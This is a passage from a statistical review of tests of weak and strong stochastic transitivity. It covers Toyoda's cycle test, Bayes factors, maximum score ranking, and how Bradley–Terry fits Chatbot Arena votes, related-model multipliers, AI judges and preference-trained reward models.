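The improved test saves few comparisons if a ranking exists, because confirming a ranking requires a decision on almost every pair. In a simulation with six items, where the favourite in each pair had a 60% chance of winning, it used 25,639 comparisons on average and the basic test used 25,919. The improved test stopped much earlier when the table contained cycles, and more cycles made it faster, because one cycle is enough to refute a ranking.

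The test's weakness is that it needs a margin, which nobody knows in advance. Haddenhorst and colleagues also give a version that works without one, as long as no pair is exactly even. The number of comparisons this version needs depends on the closest pairs. If the favourite in a pair wins with probability 1/2 + h, deciding that pair takes on the order of log log(1/h)/h² comparisons, which grows without limit as h approaches zero.

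### Evidence against the most plausible cycle

Toyoda's test uses a fixed number k of comparisons per pair and needs no margin to control false positives. It looks at each triple of items and asks how strongly the data contradict a cycle. If one item won a share x of a pair's comparisons, the evidence that the pair is not even is

D(x) = 2k [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2(1 − x))].

A triple can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test adds up D over the pairs whose majority contradicts that cycle. The test statistic T is the smallest of these sums across all triples and both directions, so it measures the evidence against the cycle that the data contradict least.

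In the earlier example, three items are ranked 1, 2, 3, and every favourite wins 60 of 100 comparisons. In one possible cycle, item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1. Only the last of these contradicts the data, so the sum is D(0.6) = 4.03. The opposite cycle contradicts the data in two pairs, so its sum is 8.05. T is the smaller of the two sums. It is below the 5% cut-off of 4.23, so the test does not reject (p = 0.056) and the ranking is not certified. With 110 comparisons per pair and the same shares, T is 4.43 and the test rejects (p = 0.045).

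Each 60–40 result is significant on its own in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The ranking needs stronger evidence because the cut-off has to cover the worst case, in which item 3 always beats item 1 and item 2 is exactly even with both. Weak stochastic transitivity fails in this case because item 1 is at least even against item 2, and item 2 against item 3, but item 1 always loses to item 3. A ranking can still appear to hold by chance, either because item 2 seems to beat item 1 or because item 3 seems to beat item 2.

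For large k, T in this case follows a mixture distribution: it is zero with probability 1/4, chi-squared with one degree of freedom with probability 1/2, and chi-squared with two degrees of freedom with probability 1/4. The cut-offs are 2.95, 4.23 and 7.29 at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels.

The example also shows that the test often fails to certify a correct ranking near its limit. If the true probabilities are all 0.6, the test certifies the ranking only about 39% of the time with 100 comparisons per pair, and reaching 80% takes about 210 per pair. With three or fewer comparisons per pair, T cannot exceed 4.16, so the test never rejects, even if every result agrees with the ranking.

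### Why the cut-off does not depend on the number of items

Toyoda proves that this test needs no correction for the number of triples, even with many items, whereas the test of strong transitivity needs a heavy one. If no ranking exists, at least one triple violates WST. The test can certify a ranking only if the value for every triple exceeds the cut-off, including the violating one. The probability of a false certification is therefore at most the probability that this one triple passes, which can be bounded by analysing only three items.

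The bound is exact for every k. The worst three items reach it, and so does any larger set formed by adding items that lose every comparison to all the items before them. The new triples always pass, so they do not reduce the error probability. In the previous section's triple test of strong transitivity, by contrast, a single triple was enough for a rejection, and every extra triple added a chance of a false rejection.

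More items make a true ranking harder to certify, since one unlucky triple is enough to prevent certification. Let Δ be the distance from the true table to the nearest table without a ranking, measured by the largest change in any single win probability. Toyoda proves that the probability of failing to certify a true ranking tends to zero if Δ is large compared with √(log n / k). It is not known whether a smaller Δ would be enough.

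Because of the logarithm, the number of comparisons needed per pair grows slowly with n. If every favourite wins with probability 0.6, 53 items need about 780 comparisons per pair for 80% power, less than four times as many as three items need. But 53 items form 1,378 pairs instead of three, so the total exceeds a million comparisons.

### False positives and power in simulations

Toyoda compares this test with the improved test of Haddenhorst and colleagues, with a margin of h = 0.04. The simulations use 3, 10 and 15 items, 100 to 900 comparisons per pair and 2,000 repetitions per setting.

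In the worst case described above, Toyoda's test falsely certifies a ranking about 5% of the time, regardless of the number of items and comparisons. The older test's false-positive rate rises far above 5% as the number of comparisons grows. It keeps comparing an even pair until one item gets far enough ahead, which eventually happens by chance. With three items, a false certification requires the wrong leader in at least one of the two even pairs, so its probability approaches 75% as the data grow. The older test's guarantee does not cover this case, because even pairs violate its margin assumption. When Toyoda tried a table with a cycle whose probabilities were all 0.1 away from 1/2, neither test ever falsely certified a ranking.

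If every favourite wins with probability 0.55, the margin assumption is true and the older test generally has more power. With three items, the older test requires a lead of 24 wins in a pair, which takes about 240 comparisons on average. With 300 comparisons, Toyoda's test requires item 1 to win about 56% against item 3, which happens less than half the time when the true probability is 0.55.

If the favourites win with probability 0.65, Toyoda's test reaches high power sooner than the older test, especially with 15 items. The older test divides its error limit among the pairs, so the lead it requires rises from 24 wins with three items to 49 with 15, while the cut-off for Toyoda's test stays at 4.23. An analyst who cannot rule out near-ties has good reason to prefer Toyoda's test, because its error guarantee covers them, at least for large k.

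### Bayes factors as positive evidence

Psychologists have used Bayes factors for the same purpose. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, reanalysed the choices of 30 people among five lotteries, with 20 choices per pair. Kalenscher and colleagues, who ran the original study, had classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive. The Bayes factors favoured WST for eight people, and for six they favoured a model in which the person switches between consistent rankings. They favoured models that allow intransitivity for seven people and were inconclusive for the other nine.

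A Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data. Here it compares WST with a model that has no restrictions. Each of the ten pairs can favour either option, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 120 of these correspond to a ranking. The Bayes factor in favour of WST therefore cannot exceed 1,024/120 = 8.53, which it reaches when the data leave no doubt about the ranking. Four of the 30 people have exactly this value.

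With three items, the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity (WST) against an unrestricted model can be at most 8/6 = 1.33. Brown and colleagues require 3.16 for strong evidence, so this comparison could never strongly support a ranking of three items. Comparing WST with the hypothesis that it fails, as Toyoda's test does, would remove this limit.

### Near-ties and pairs that never met

Only some near-ties prevent certification. The table shows the results of applying Toyoda's formula to observed shares from 100 comparisons per pair. In the forward cycle, item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 and item 3 beats item 1. In the reverse cycle, each of these results is reversed.

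| Shares for 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | Against forward cycle | Against reverse cycle | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 4.03 | 8.05 | 4.03 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.70 | 16.46 | 16.46 | 16.46 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.51 | 0.04 | 32.91 | 0.04 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.90 | 73.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the second row, items 1 and 2 are exactly even, but both clearly beat item 3. Either order of the first two gives a valid ranking, so the test rejects easily. In the third row, items 1 and 3 are nearly even although item 2 lies between them. If item 3 were slightly favoured over item 1, the three would form a cycle. The last row has two near-ties that share item 2, and small changes to both would create the reverse cycle.

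A near-tie is therefore harmless only if the two items are neighbours in the ranking and neither has another near-tie. If a favourite wins 51% of the time against an item two places below, certifying the ranking with 80% power takes about 21,000 comparisons of that pair, and if the pair is exactly even, more data do not help.

A pair that never met has the same effect as a tie, since the data cannot show which item is the favourite. Suppose item 1 always beat item 2, and item 2 always beat item 3, but items 1 and 3 never met. The data are consistent with a cycle in which item 3 beats item 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two results would make item 1 a strong favourite over item 3, but WST cannot be used to fill the gap because it is the claim under test.

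With n items, at most n/2 pairs (rounded down) can remain undecided, because each must consist of neighbours in the ranking and no two can share an item. Haddenhorst and colleagues put the maximum at (n + 1)/3, rounded down, which is too low for some n. If items 1 and 2 both beat items 3 and 4, the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 can both remain undecided, but their formula allows only one undecided pair among four items. For 53 items, the correct maximum is 26, so certification requires deciding at least 1,352 of the 1,378 pairs. Toyoda develops the theory for equal numbers of comparisons per pair and leaves unbalanced and incomplete schedules to future work.

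Finding only a Condorcet winner, an item that is the favourite against every other, takes far fewer comparisons. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits*, give a sequential test that either names this item or declares that none exists. For a given margin h, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to n instead of n². If the favourite always won, 99 well-chosen pairs among 53 items would be enough.

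A Condorcet winner can exist even if the items below it form cycles. In a Chatbot Arena data set, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 won most of its comparisons against each of the other selected models, although the data violate stricter conditions. These are observed majorities, not the result of a test.

### Ranking the items if WST is assumed

If analysts are willing to assume WST, they can rank the items without deciding every pair. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, propose choosing the ranking that maximises

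Σ (w_ij − w_ji),

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ranked above j, and w_ij is the number of times i beat j. This is the same as minimising upsets. Each pair in the correct order adds a positive amount on average, so the true ranking has the highest expected total. A pair that never met adds nothing to the sum, whichever way round it is.

The method assumes that no pair is exactly even. Suppose also that every favourite's win probability exceeds 1/2 by at least a fixed amount, and that each potential comparison among the n items takes place with probability around u. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order is then at most of order log n/(nu), even if each pair meets only a few times. This share tends to zero as n grows if u shrinks more slowly than log n/n. Zhang and Chen prove that no method can improve on their general error bound by more than a logarithmic factor. Under WST,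 so few comparisons are not enough to estimate the win probabilities accurately, but they are enough to estimate the ranking, because many comparisons together determine each item's place.

The guarantee holds on average across pairs, not for any particular pair. The estimator returns a ranking even if the true table contains cycles, so it cannot replace a test of WST.

In simulations, Zhang and Chen allowed up to five comparisons per pair, about two on average. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

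| True win probabilities of favourites | Items | Bradley–Terry | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random between 0.5 and 1 | 100 | 6.83 | 2.69 |
| | 500 | 3.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.75–0.85 within each half of the ranking, 0.65–0.75 between halves | 100 | 8.41 | 1.66 |
| | 500 | 5.37 | 0.29 |
| From a Bradley–Terry model | 100 | 3.16 | 5.45 |
| | 500 | 1.40 | 2.50 |

The new method makes far fewer errors in the first two settings, which satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate strong stochastic transitivity. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, the new method puts over 70% more pairs in the wrong order, though Zhang and Chen describe this disadvantage as slight.

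To avoid an exhaustive search, Zhang and Chen start from a smooth approximation and repeatedly try all orders of three neighbouring items. In more than 95% of their simulations, the search found a ranking that scored at least as well as the true one, which is all their error bound requires. They caution that the search may work less well in other settings.

They also apply the method to men's professional tennis from 2000 to 2018, with 875 players. Only 7.13% of the pairs ever met, so about 355,000 pairs are undecided, but a ranking can be certified only if at most 437 are. The new ranking and the Bradley–Terry ranking have a Kendall correlation of 0.47, so they disagree about the order of roughly a quarter of all pairs.

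In one disagreement, Bradley–Terry ranks Roger Federer above Rafael Nadal, while the maximum score method ranks Nadal above Federer. Zhang and Chen prefer the second order because Nadal won 24 of their 40 career matches. But the maximum score method is designed to agree with head-to-head records, so this record is not independent support for its ranking. The record is also weak evidence by itself, because if the two players were evenly matched, one of them would win at least 24 of 40 matches about 27% of the time.

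## Bradley–Terry scores on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one of them or calls a tie. The site's operators turn these votes into a leaderboard by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Some pairs of language models have thousands of votes, so researchers can detect departures from the Bradley–Terry model that would be too small to detect in a sports season, where two teams play each other far fewer times.

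### From votes to scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena first used Elo ratings, which adjust the scores of the two competing models after every vote. It now fits all the votes together. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the joint fit converges to the true scores if true scores exist, whereas ratings updated vote by vote do not. The published scores are rescaled Bradley–Terry scores. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, and a 50-point lead means an expected win rate of 57%. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

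Some pairs receive many more votes than others, partly because Arena shows new and leading models more often. In its policy, last updated in April 2026, Arena promises that reweighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. The scores depend partly on the weights if the Bradley–Terry model fails, but hardly at all if it holds, because every weighting then leads to the same scores in the long run.

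In the earlier table, p_12 = 0.6, p_23 = 0.7 and p_13 = 0.65. With equal weight on every pair, the fit puts item 1 ahead of item 2 by 36 points. If nearly all the weight falls on the votes between items 1 and 2, the lead approaches 70 points. Using only the results against item 3 would put item 1 about 40 points behind item 2. Reweighting makes the estimate independent of the sampling rates, but it does not make any of these numbers the true lead.

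Arena also reports a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given all the models' confidence intervals. These intervals narrow as votes accumulate, whether or not one score per model describes the votes.

### A general test for cycles

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested the cycle condition on a public release of 57,477 votes between 64 models. It dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models and 15,001 votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs. The comparison graph has 74 − 31 = 43 independent loops.

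Xing then split the observed log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part, as Singh and Davidov do with margins of victory. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total sum of squares, weighted by votes. Because chance alone produces some cyclic part, Xing simulated 2,000 data sets from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these data sets and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. The likelihood-ratio statistic, 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom, gives almost the same p-value, 0.007.

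The misfit is small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For evenly matched models, this corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the typical win probability. No single triangle stands out, given how many there are.

The rejection also depends on how the analyst treats ties. Counting them as half wins on the same pairs raises the p-value to 0.06, and also including sparsely compared pairs removes the evidence against the model. Dependence between votes could also explain the rejection, since the statistic is only 1.64 times its degrees of freedom.

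Xing's explanation is that voters have limited attention. In this model, the log-odds for a pair equal the real difference in quality, multiplied by a factor for how easily voters notice it, plus a term for habits such as a preference for familiar formats. An even split of votes can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few voters see. If the factor varies between pairs, the log-odds around a loop generally no longer sum to zero. But the test does not estimate these factors, so rejecting the one-score rule does not support this explanation over others.

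### Llama 3 against its smaller sibling

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are two sizes of the same model. The larger one won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that were not ties, but their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern among related models throughout Arena. They describe it with a multiplier on the score gap:

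log-odds that i beats j = k_ij (s_i − s_j).

Bradley–Terry is the case where every k_ij is 1. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and 70% to 76%.

A multiplier breaks the cycle condition in a simple way. Let models 1 and 2 be siblings with multiplier k, and let model 3 be an unrelated model with multiplier 1 against both. The log-odds around the loop are k(s_1 − s_2), s_2 − s_3 and s_3 − s_1, which sum to

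(k − 1)(s_1 − s_2).

For the two Llama models, the direct log-odds are 0.606 and the implied log-odds are 0.418, so the loop sum is 0.188 and the ratio is 1.45. If votes are independent, the direct log-odds have a standard error of about 0.024, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though Bakshi and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration.

### Why the relations have to come first

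Giving every pair its own free positive multiplier instead, and looking for large values, would test nothing. The model could then reproduce any table in which the favourites follow a strict ranking, using any scores in the right order. An analyst could always replace a large k_12 with a larger gap between s_1 and s_2 and adjust the other multipliers to match.

Statistical models that allow correlated performances are less flexible. In 2025, Ameli and colleagues fitted one to an earlier snapshot of the Arena log. In Thurstone's terms, they let the noise in different chatbots' performances be correlated. If two chatbots have highly correlated noise, most of it cancels when voters compare them, so the better one wins more often. With equal noise variances, a correlation of ρ multiplies the score gap by 1/√(1 − ρ) relative to uncorrelated chatbots, so a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation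 of 0.47.

The extra flexibility brought little benefit on new data. Bakshi and colleagues describe the original predictions as mixed across metrics. They reproduced the correlated model, which has four additional parameters per language model, and handled ties the same way in it and in plain Bradley–Terry, with a separate tie tendency for each language model. They also tried a model with intransitive preferences and a version of Xing's per-pair scale. None of the three reduced the average log loss on held-out votes by more than 0.0002, from about 1.05, and all did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the training data.

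Bakshi and colleagues therefore used public names and documentation, rather than votes, to label each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two other models from one lab, or unrelated. They assigned the labels before any vote entered the analysis, so the votes could not influence them. Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1, and each of the three kinds of relation has its own multiplier. These three multipliers are free parameters, and the null hypothesis is that they all equal 1.

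### The multipliers

The main data set has 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes leaves 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The table gives the estimates and several checks.

| | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs in the 2024 data | 17 | 49 | 119 |
| Multiplier, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
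| 95% interval | 1.20–1.76 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.01–1.19 |
| Slope through shared opponents | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Multiplier, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Multiplier, ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Multiplier in the 2025 data, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic against Bradley–Terry is 177.6 on 3 degrees of freedom. The votes are overdispersed by a factor of 1.71, and dividing the statistic by this factor gives 104, compared with a 5% critical value of 7.8. The intervals come from resampling whole families of models, to account for pairs that share a model. The intervals for versions are wide because the 17 pairs belong to only 12 families.

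The check through shared opponents does not require fitting multipliers. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the separate votes against those opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, a line fitted through these values should have a slope of 1, and for unrelated pairs the slope is 0.99. Noise in the implied log-odds would normally flatten the line, so it does not explain slopes above 1. Related models tend to have similar scores, and the slope for unrelated pairs rises to 1.08 when scores are close. But when unrelated pairs are given the same distribution of score gaps as related pairs, their slope is between 0.98 and 1.00.

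Fitting separate scores for each week barely changes the multipliers (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13), so changes over time explain little of the effect. They could have produced it if siblings had met each other in different weeks from their other opponents. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99, so joining at about the same time is not enough to produce the effect.

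The 2025 data contain 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. For pairs with at least 30 votes, the three multipliers are again above 1, and a joint test against Bradley–Terry gives p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for overdispersion. With the 50-vote minimum used for the 2024 data, the multipliers are 1.23, 1.21 and 1.16, but the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The replication supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

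### What a general test would have missed

In the 2025 data, a test aimed at the related models has much more power than a general test of Bradley–Terry. The data include 981 pairs with at least 30 votes, so the general test has about 929 degrees of freedom, and its statistic has a standard deviation of about 43 under the null hypothesis. Misfit from the related models adds roughly 10 to the statistic. At the 5% level, the general test would detect a misfit of this size about 8% of the time, whereas a test with three degrees of freedom would detect it almost 80% of the time. As with misfit in a few unknown pairs, the general test adds up noise from hundreds of comparisons unrelated to the effect.

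In the larger 2024 data, a general test rejects overwhelmingly but does not identify a cause. The dispersion is 1.71 on about 2,520 degrees of freedom, which puts Pearson's statistic some 25 standard deviations above its expected value. Related models account for only about a tenth of the excess. The rest may come from changes in the models, differences between prompts and voters, dependent votes, or departures that nobody has thought to test.

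### Ties

Related models tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. This explains why the multipliers shrink when ties count as half wins. If a share t of the votes are ties, counting them as half wins multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − t when the models are close. The multiplier for versions relative to unrelated pairs should then fall from 1.37 to 1.37 × 0.56/0.65 = 1.18, close to the estimate of 1.19. For sizes, the same calculation gives 1.10, which matches the estimate. Arena counts ties as half wins, which hides much of the misfit but does not remove its cause.

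Davidson's 1970 model instead treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is the log-odds from the scores, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and a tie parameter ν. Bakshi and colleagues let ν depend on the relation between the two language models, which separates a tendency to tie from one-sided results when there is no tie, and they find both. The multiplier for versions falls to 1.21 if every tie counts but rises to 1.43 if only plain ties do. The estimates for sizes and for models of one lab hardly change, so they are more reliable.

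Less noise in the comparison would produce both more ties and more one-sided wins. Suppose that voters call a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a fixed threshold, and that the noise has a normal distribution. If unrelated models of equal strength tie 35% of the time, the noise in comparisons between versions must be 22% smaller to give 44% ties. Among the votes that are not ties, this would produce a multiplier of about 1.39, close to the observed 1.37. For comparisons between sizes, the predicted multiplier is 1.35, somewhat above the observed 1.26. These predictions are probably a little high, because related models also have closer scores, which makes ties more common.

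### What changes on the leaderboard

With more than a million votes, an effect can be highly significant and still make little practical difference. Scores that allow for relations between models have a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the plain Bradley–Terry scores. Scores change by 2.2 points on average, which shifts a win probability near 50% by about 0.3 percentage points, and no score changes by more than 8 points. No two sibling models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so related pairs have little influence on the scores.

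The multipliers also leave the favourite in every pair unchanged, because a positive multiplier cannot reverse the sign of a score gap. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore holds in this model. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, because an unrelated model up to 33 points below Llama 3 8B would lose to Llama 3 70B less often than Llama 3 8B does. Moderate stochastic transitivity also holds as long as the multipliers lie between 1 and 2. He and Natenzon's model predicts this pattern when similar options are easier to compare.

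The errors matter more to a lab that wants to know how often its new model beats its old one. On held-out 2024 votes between related models, the actual log-odds were 1.09 times those predicted from plain scores, so the plain scores made these matchups look too even. The error is smaller than expected from the multipliers because most related pairs share only a lab, and because votes between siblings also help determine the plain scores. For a typical score gap between siblings, a 10% error in the log-odds changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point.

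Allowing for relations between models lowers the average log loss on random held-out votes by only about 0.001, or 0.1%, and nearly all of this comes from better predictions of ties. Bakshi and colleagues also applied the multipliers from the 2024 data, unchanged, to the 2025 models. The result was inconclusive, and the multipliers made the odds slightly too extreme. With scores taken only from votes between unrelated models, the best single multiplier for all relatives was 1.11 in the 2025 data and 1.10 for new releases late in the 2024 data. These values may be a better guide to future models than 1.37.

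Collecting more votes against other opponents does not solve the problem. The table, based on simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, shows the typical error, in percentage points, in a new model's estimated win rate against its predecessor.

| Votes for the new model | Against unrelated models, plain scores | Against unrelated models, with multiplier | Directly against its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
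| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With plain scores, the error levels off at about 2.5 points because the model is wrong, while the error of direct votes keeps falling. The simulations use the multipliers from the 2024 data, and the bias would be smaller if the true multipliers were closer to 1.1. Direct votes would still be the simplest way to compare a new version with the old one.

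### Similar answers, different voters or different prompts

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people distinguish similar options more sharply than a single score per option implies. Two versions of a model often give much the same answer, so a voter compares only the details that differ. Answers from unrelated models may differ in tone, length and format, so the choice depends more on taste.

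The text of the answers partly supports this account. Bakshi and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers were in wording, formatting and meaning. In the 2025 data, each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording was associated with a 12% higher multiplier, and the labels for relations added almost no information once the model included wording. In a 2024 release, formatting was the best predictor and the labels still added information. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets. These are only associations, and Bakshi and colleagues developed the measures on the same data.

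Differences among voters could produce the same pattern even if every voter followed Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose that model 1 scores 0.4 higher on average than its sibling, model 2, and that an unrelated model 3 has the same average score as model 2. Half of the voters like the siblings' style, which adds 1 to both siblings' scores, and the other half dislike it, which subtracts 1. The effect of style cancels when the siblings are compared with each other, so model 1 beats model 2 with probability 0.599. Against model 3, model 1 wins 80.2% of the votes from the first group and 35.4% from the second, or 57.8% overall, while model 2 wins half overall. The results against model 3 therefore imply log-odds of 0.32 between the siblings. The log-odds from their direct comparison are 0.4, which is 1.27 times as large, about the same as the multiplier for sizes.

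The same calculation works if the two groups are prompts, for instance if both siblings are strong at coding and weak at poetry. Related models tend to succeed on the same topics. But when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for each of 20 topics, the multipliers in the 2025 data rose slightly, to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Differences between these topics therefore do not explain the effect, although prompts within a topic still vary widely. Arena's voters judge each prompt only once, so its data cannot be used to separate the effect of similar answers from that of pooling different prompts and voters.

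Xing's attention model seems to predict the opposite for near-copies, since voters should find it hard to tell them apart. The higher tie rate fits that prediction, but the one-sided results among the non-tied votes do not.

### AI judges

Language models can judge the same answers many times, so a study can hold the prompt fixed. Bakshi and colleagues had eight models answer 200 Arena prompts. Four other models then chose the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in total. The eight models included two pairs that differed in version and two pairs that differed in size.

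Any multiplier other than 1 violates the cycle condition, so the choices between two answers can be used to test it. The multipliers for versions were above 1 for all four judges, and three of the four intervals excluded 1. The multipliers for sizes were clearly above 1 for only two judges. This is evidence against the assumption that each judge's choices can be described by one score per answering model. It does not show that any judge's favourites form a cycle, because these multipliers are all positive.

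The choices among three answers test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which cannot be tested with pairs. Independence requires the odds between two answers to stay the same whatever the third answer is. In the classic example of a violation, adding a blue bus to a choice between a car and a red bus takes passengers mostly from the red bus. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect with two sibling models. They compared the odds between an answer from one sibling and an answer from an unrelated model when the third answer came from the other sibling and when it came from another unrelated model of similar strength.

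| Judge | Multiplier, versions | Multiplier, sizes | Shift in log-odds, prompts pooled | Shift within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.33 | 1.16 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.49 | 0.97 | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.18 | 1.52 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.15 | 0.91 | +0.13 | +0.12 |

With all prompts pooled, adding the sibling raised the odds that the unrelated answer beat the first sibling by about 10% on average (a shift of 0.10, interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 and its interval included zero, though two judges still showed a clear shift. Much of the pooled effect therefore probably arises because siblings do well and badly on the same prompts, but similarity also seems to matter to some judges.

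Evidence from human ratings is also mixed. In the PRISM data set, 1,396 people rated several answers to their own prompts side by side. Ratings of related models tended to be high or low together, but Claude 2.0 and 2.1 were the only pair in which the presence of each model clearly reduced how often people chose the other.

### Problems that leave the fit unchanged

A leaderboard can mislead even when Bradley–Terry fits its votes. Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many private variants on Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered the same model under two names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference is within sampling error, but a company choosing between them would publish the higher score. With a standard error of about 11 points, the best of 27 identical variants would score a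 little over 20 points too high on average.

A test of fit cannot detect this selection because it checks how a variant's wins are distributed among its opponents, not how many wins the variant has.

Manipulated votes can be just as hard to detect. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the votes that most influenced the ranking. In the release that Xing analysed, reversing three of the 57,477 votes, or deleting five, was enough to change the top model. Changing so few votes would barely alter any goodness-of-fit statistic. The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost level. Across seven data sets, reversing two neighbouring models so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average.

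The votes also cannot show whether Arena measures general quality. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on a set of difficult Arena prompts, with another language model as the judge. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Companies that receive more Arena data could gain in the same way. The votes behind their wins would be genuine, and one score per model may fit those votes very well.

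Retired models cause a different problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes while the mix of prompts kept changing. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, one model beats another 10% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second. Removing it before the second task becomes common changes the final ranking. A goodness-of-fit test may detect this if the old results conflict with newer ones around a loop of models. If retirements leave two groups of models with no votes between them, the votes cannot determine which group is better.

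## Bradley–Terry reward models trained on preference pairs

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x, whereas a leaderboard gives each language model one score for all prompts. To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust a neural network so that the winner gets the higher score. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, but this assumption is hard to refute with the usual data.

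### The loss and what it assumes

For each vote, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing one, and σ is the logistic curve. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the vote, so minimising it over all votes is maximum likelihood. If the winner's score is higher by 1, the predicted probability of the vote is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the loser's score is higher by 1, the loss is 1.31.

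The loss assumes that Bradley–Terry holds separately for each prompt, so the cycle condition must hold for any three answers to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts need not be comparable, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model, but makes the same assumption. DPO replaces r(x, y) in the loss with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer under the trained model and the starting model, and β is a constant (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

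### One pair per prompt forms no loop

In a typical data set, each answer appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. With N answers and N/2 comparisons, the comparison graph is a set of separate edges with no loops. Freely chosen scores can therefore reproduce any win probabilities, and the model fits perfectly whatever people's preferences are. If seven out of ten people prefer the first answer, a score gap of 0.85 predicts 70%. With the usual single vote, the loss approaches zero as the gap grows.

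In practice, a reward model computes scores from the text instead of fitting each one freely. It usually does this through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer. This lets the model score new answers, but it also restricts the scores in ways that may not fit the votes. Suppose a reward rises in proportion to an answer's length, and an answer 100 words longer than its rival wins 60% of the votes on one prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer 200 words longer than its rival should then win 69% on another prompt. If it also wins only 60%, this reward does not fit the votes. But a reward that levels off after 100 words would fit both prompts, so Bradley–Terry could still be true. Any test on such data therefore checks Bradley–Terry together with an assumption about how scores depend on the text.

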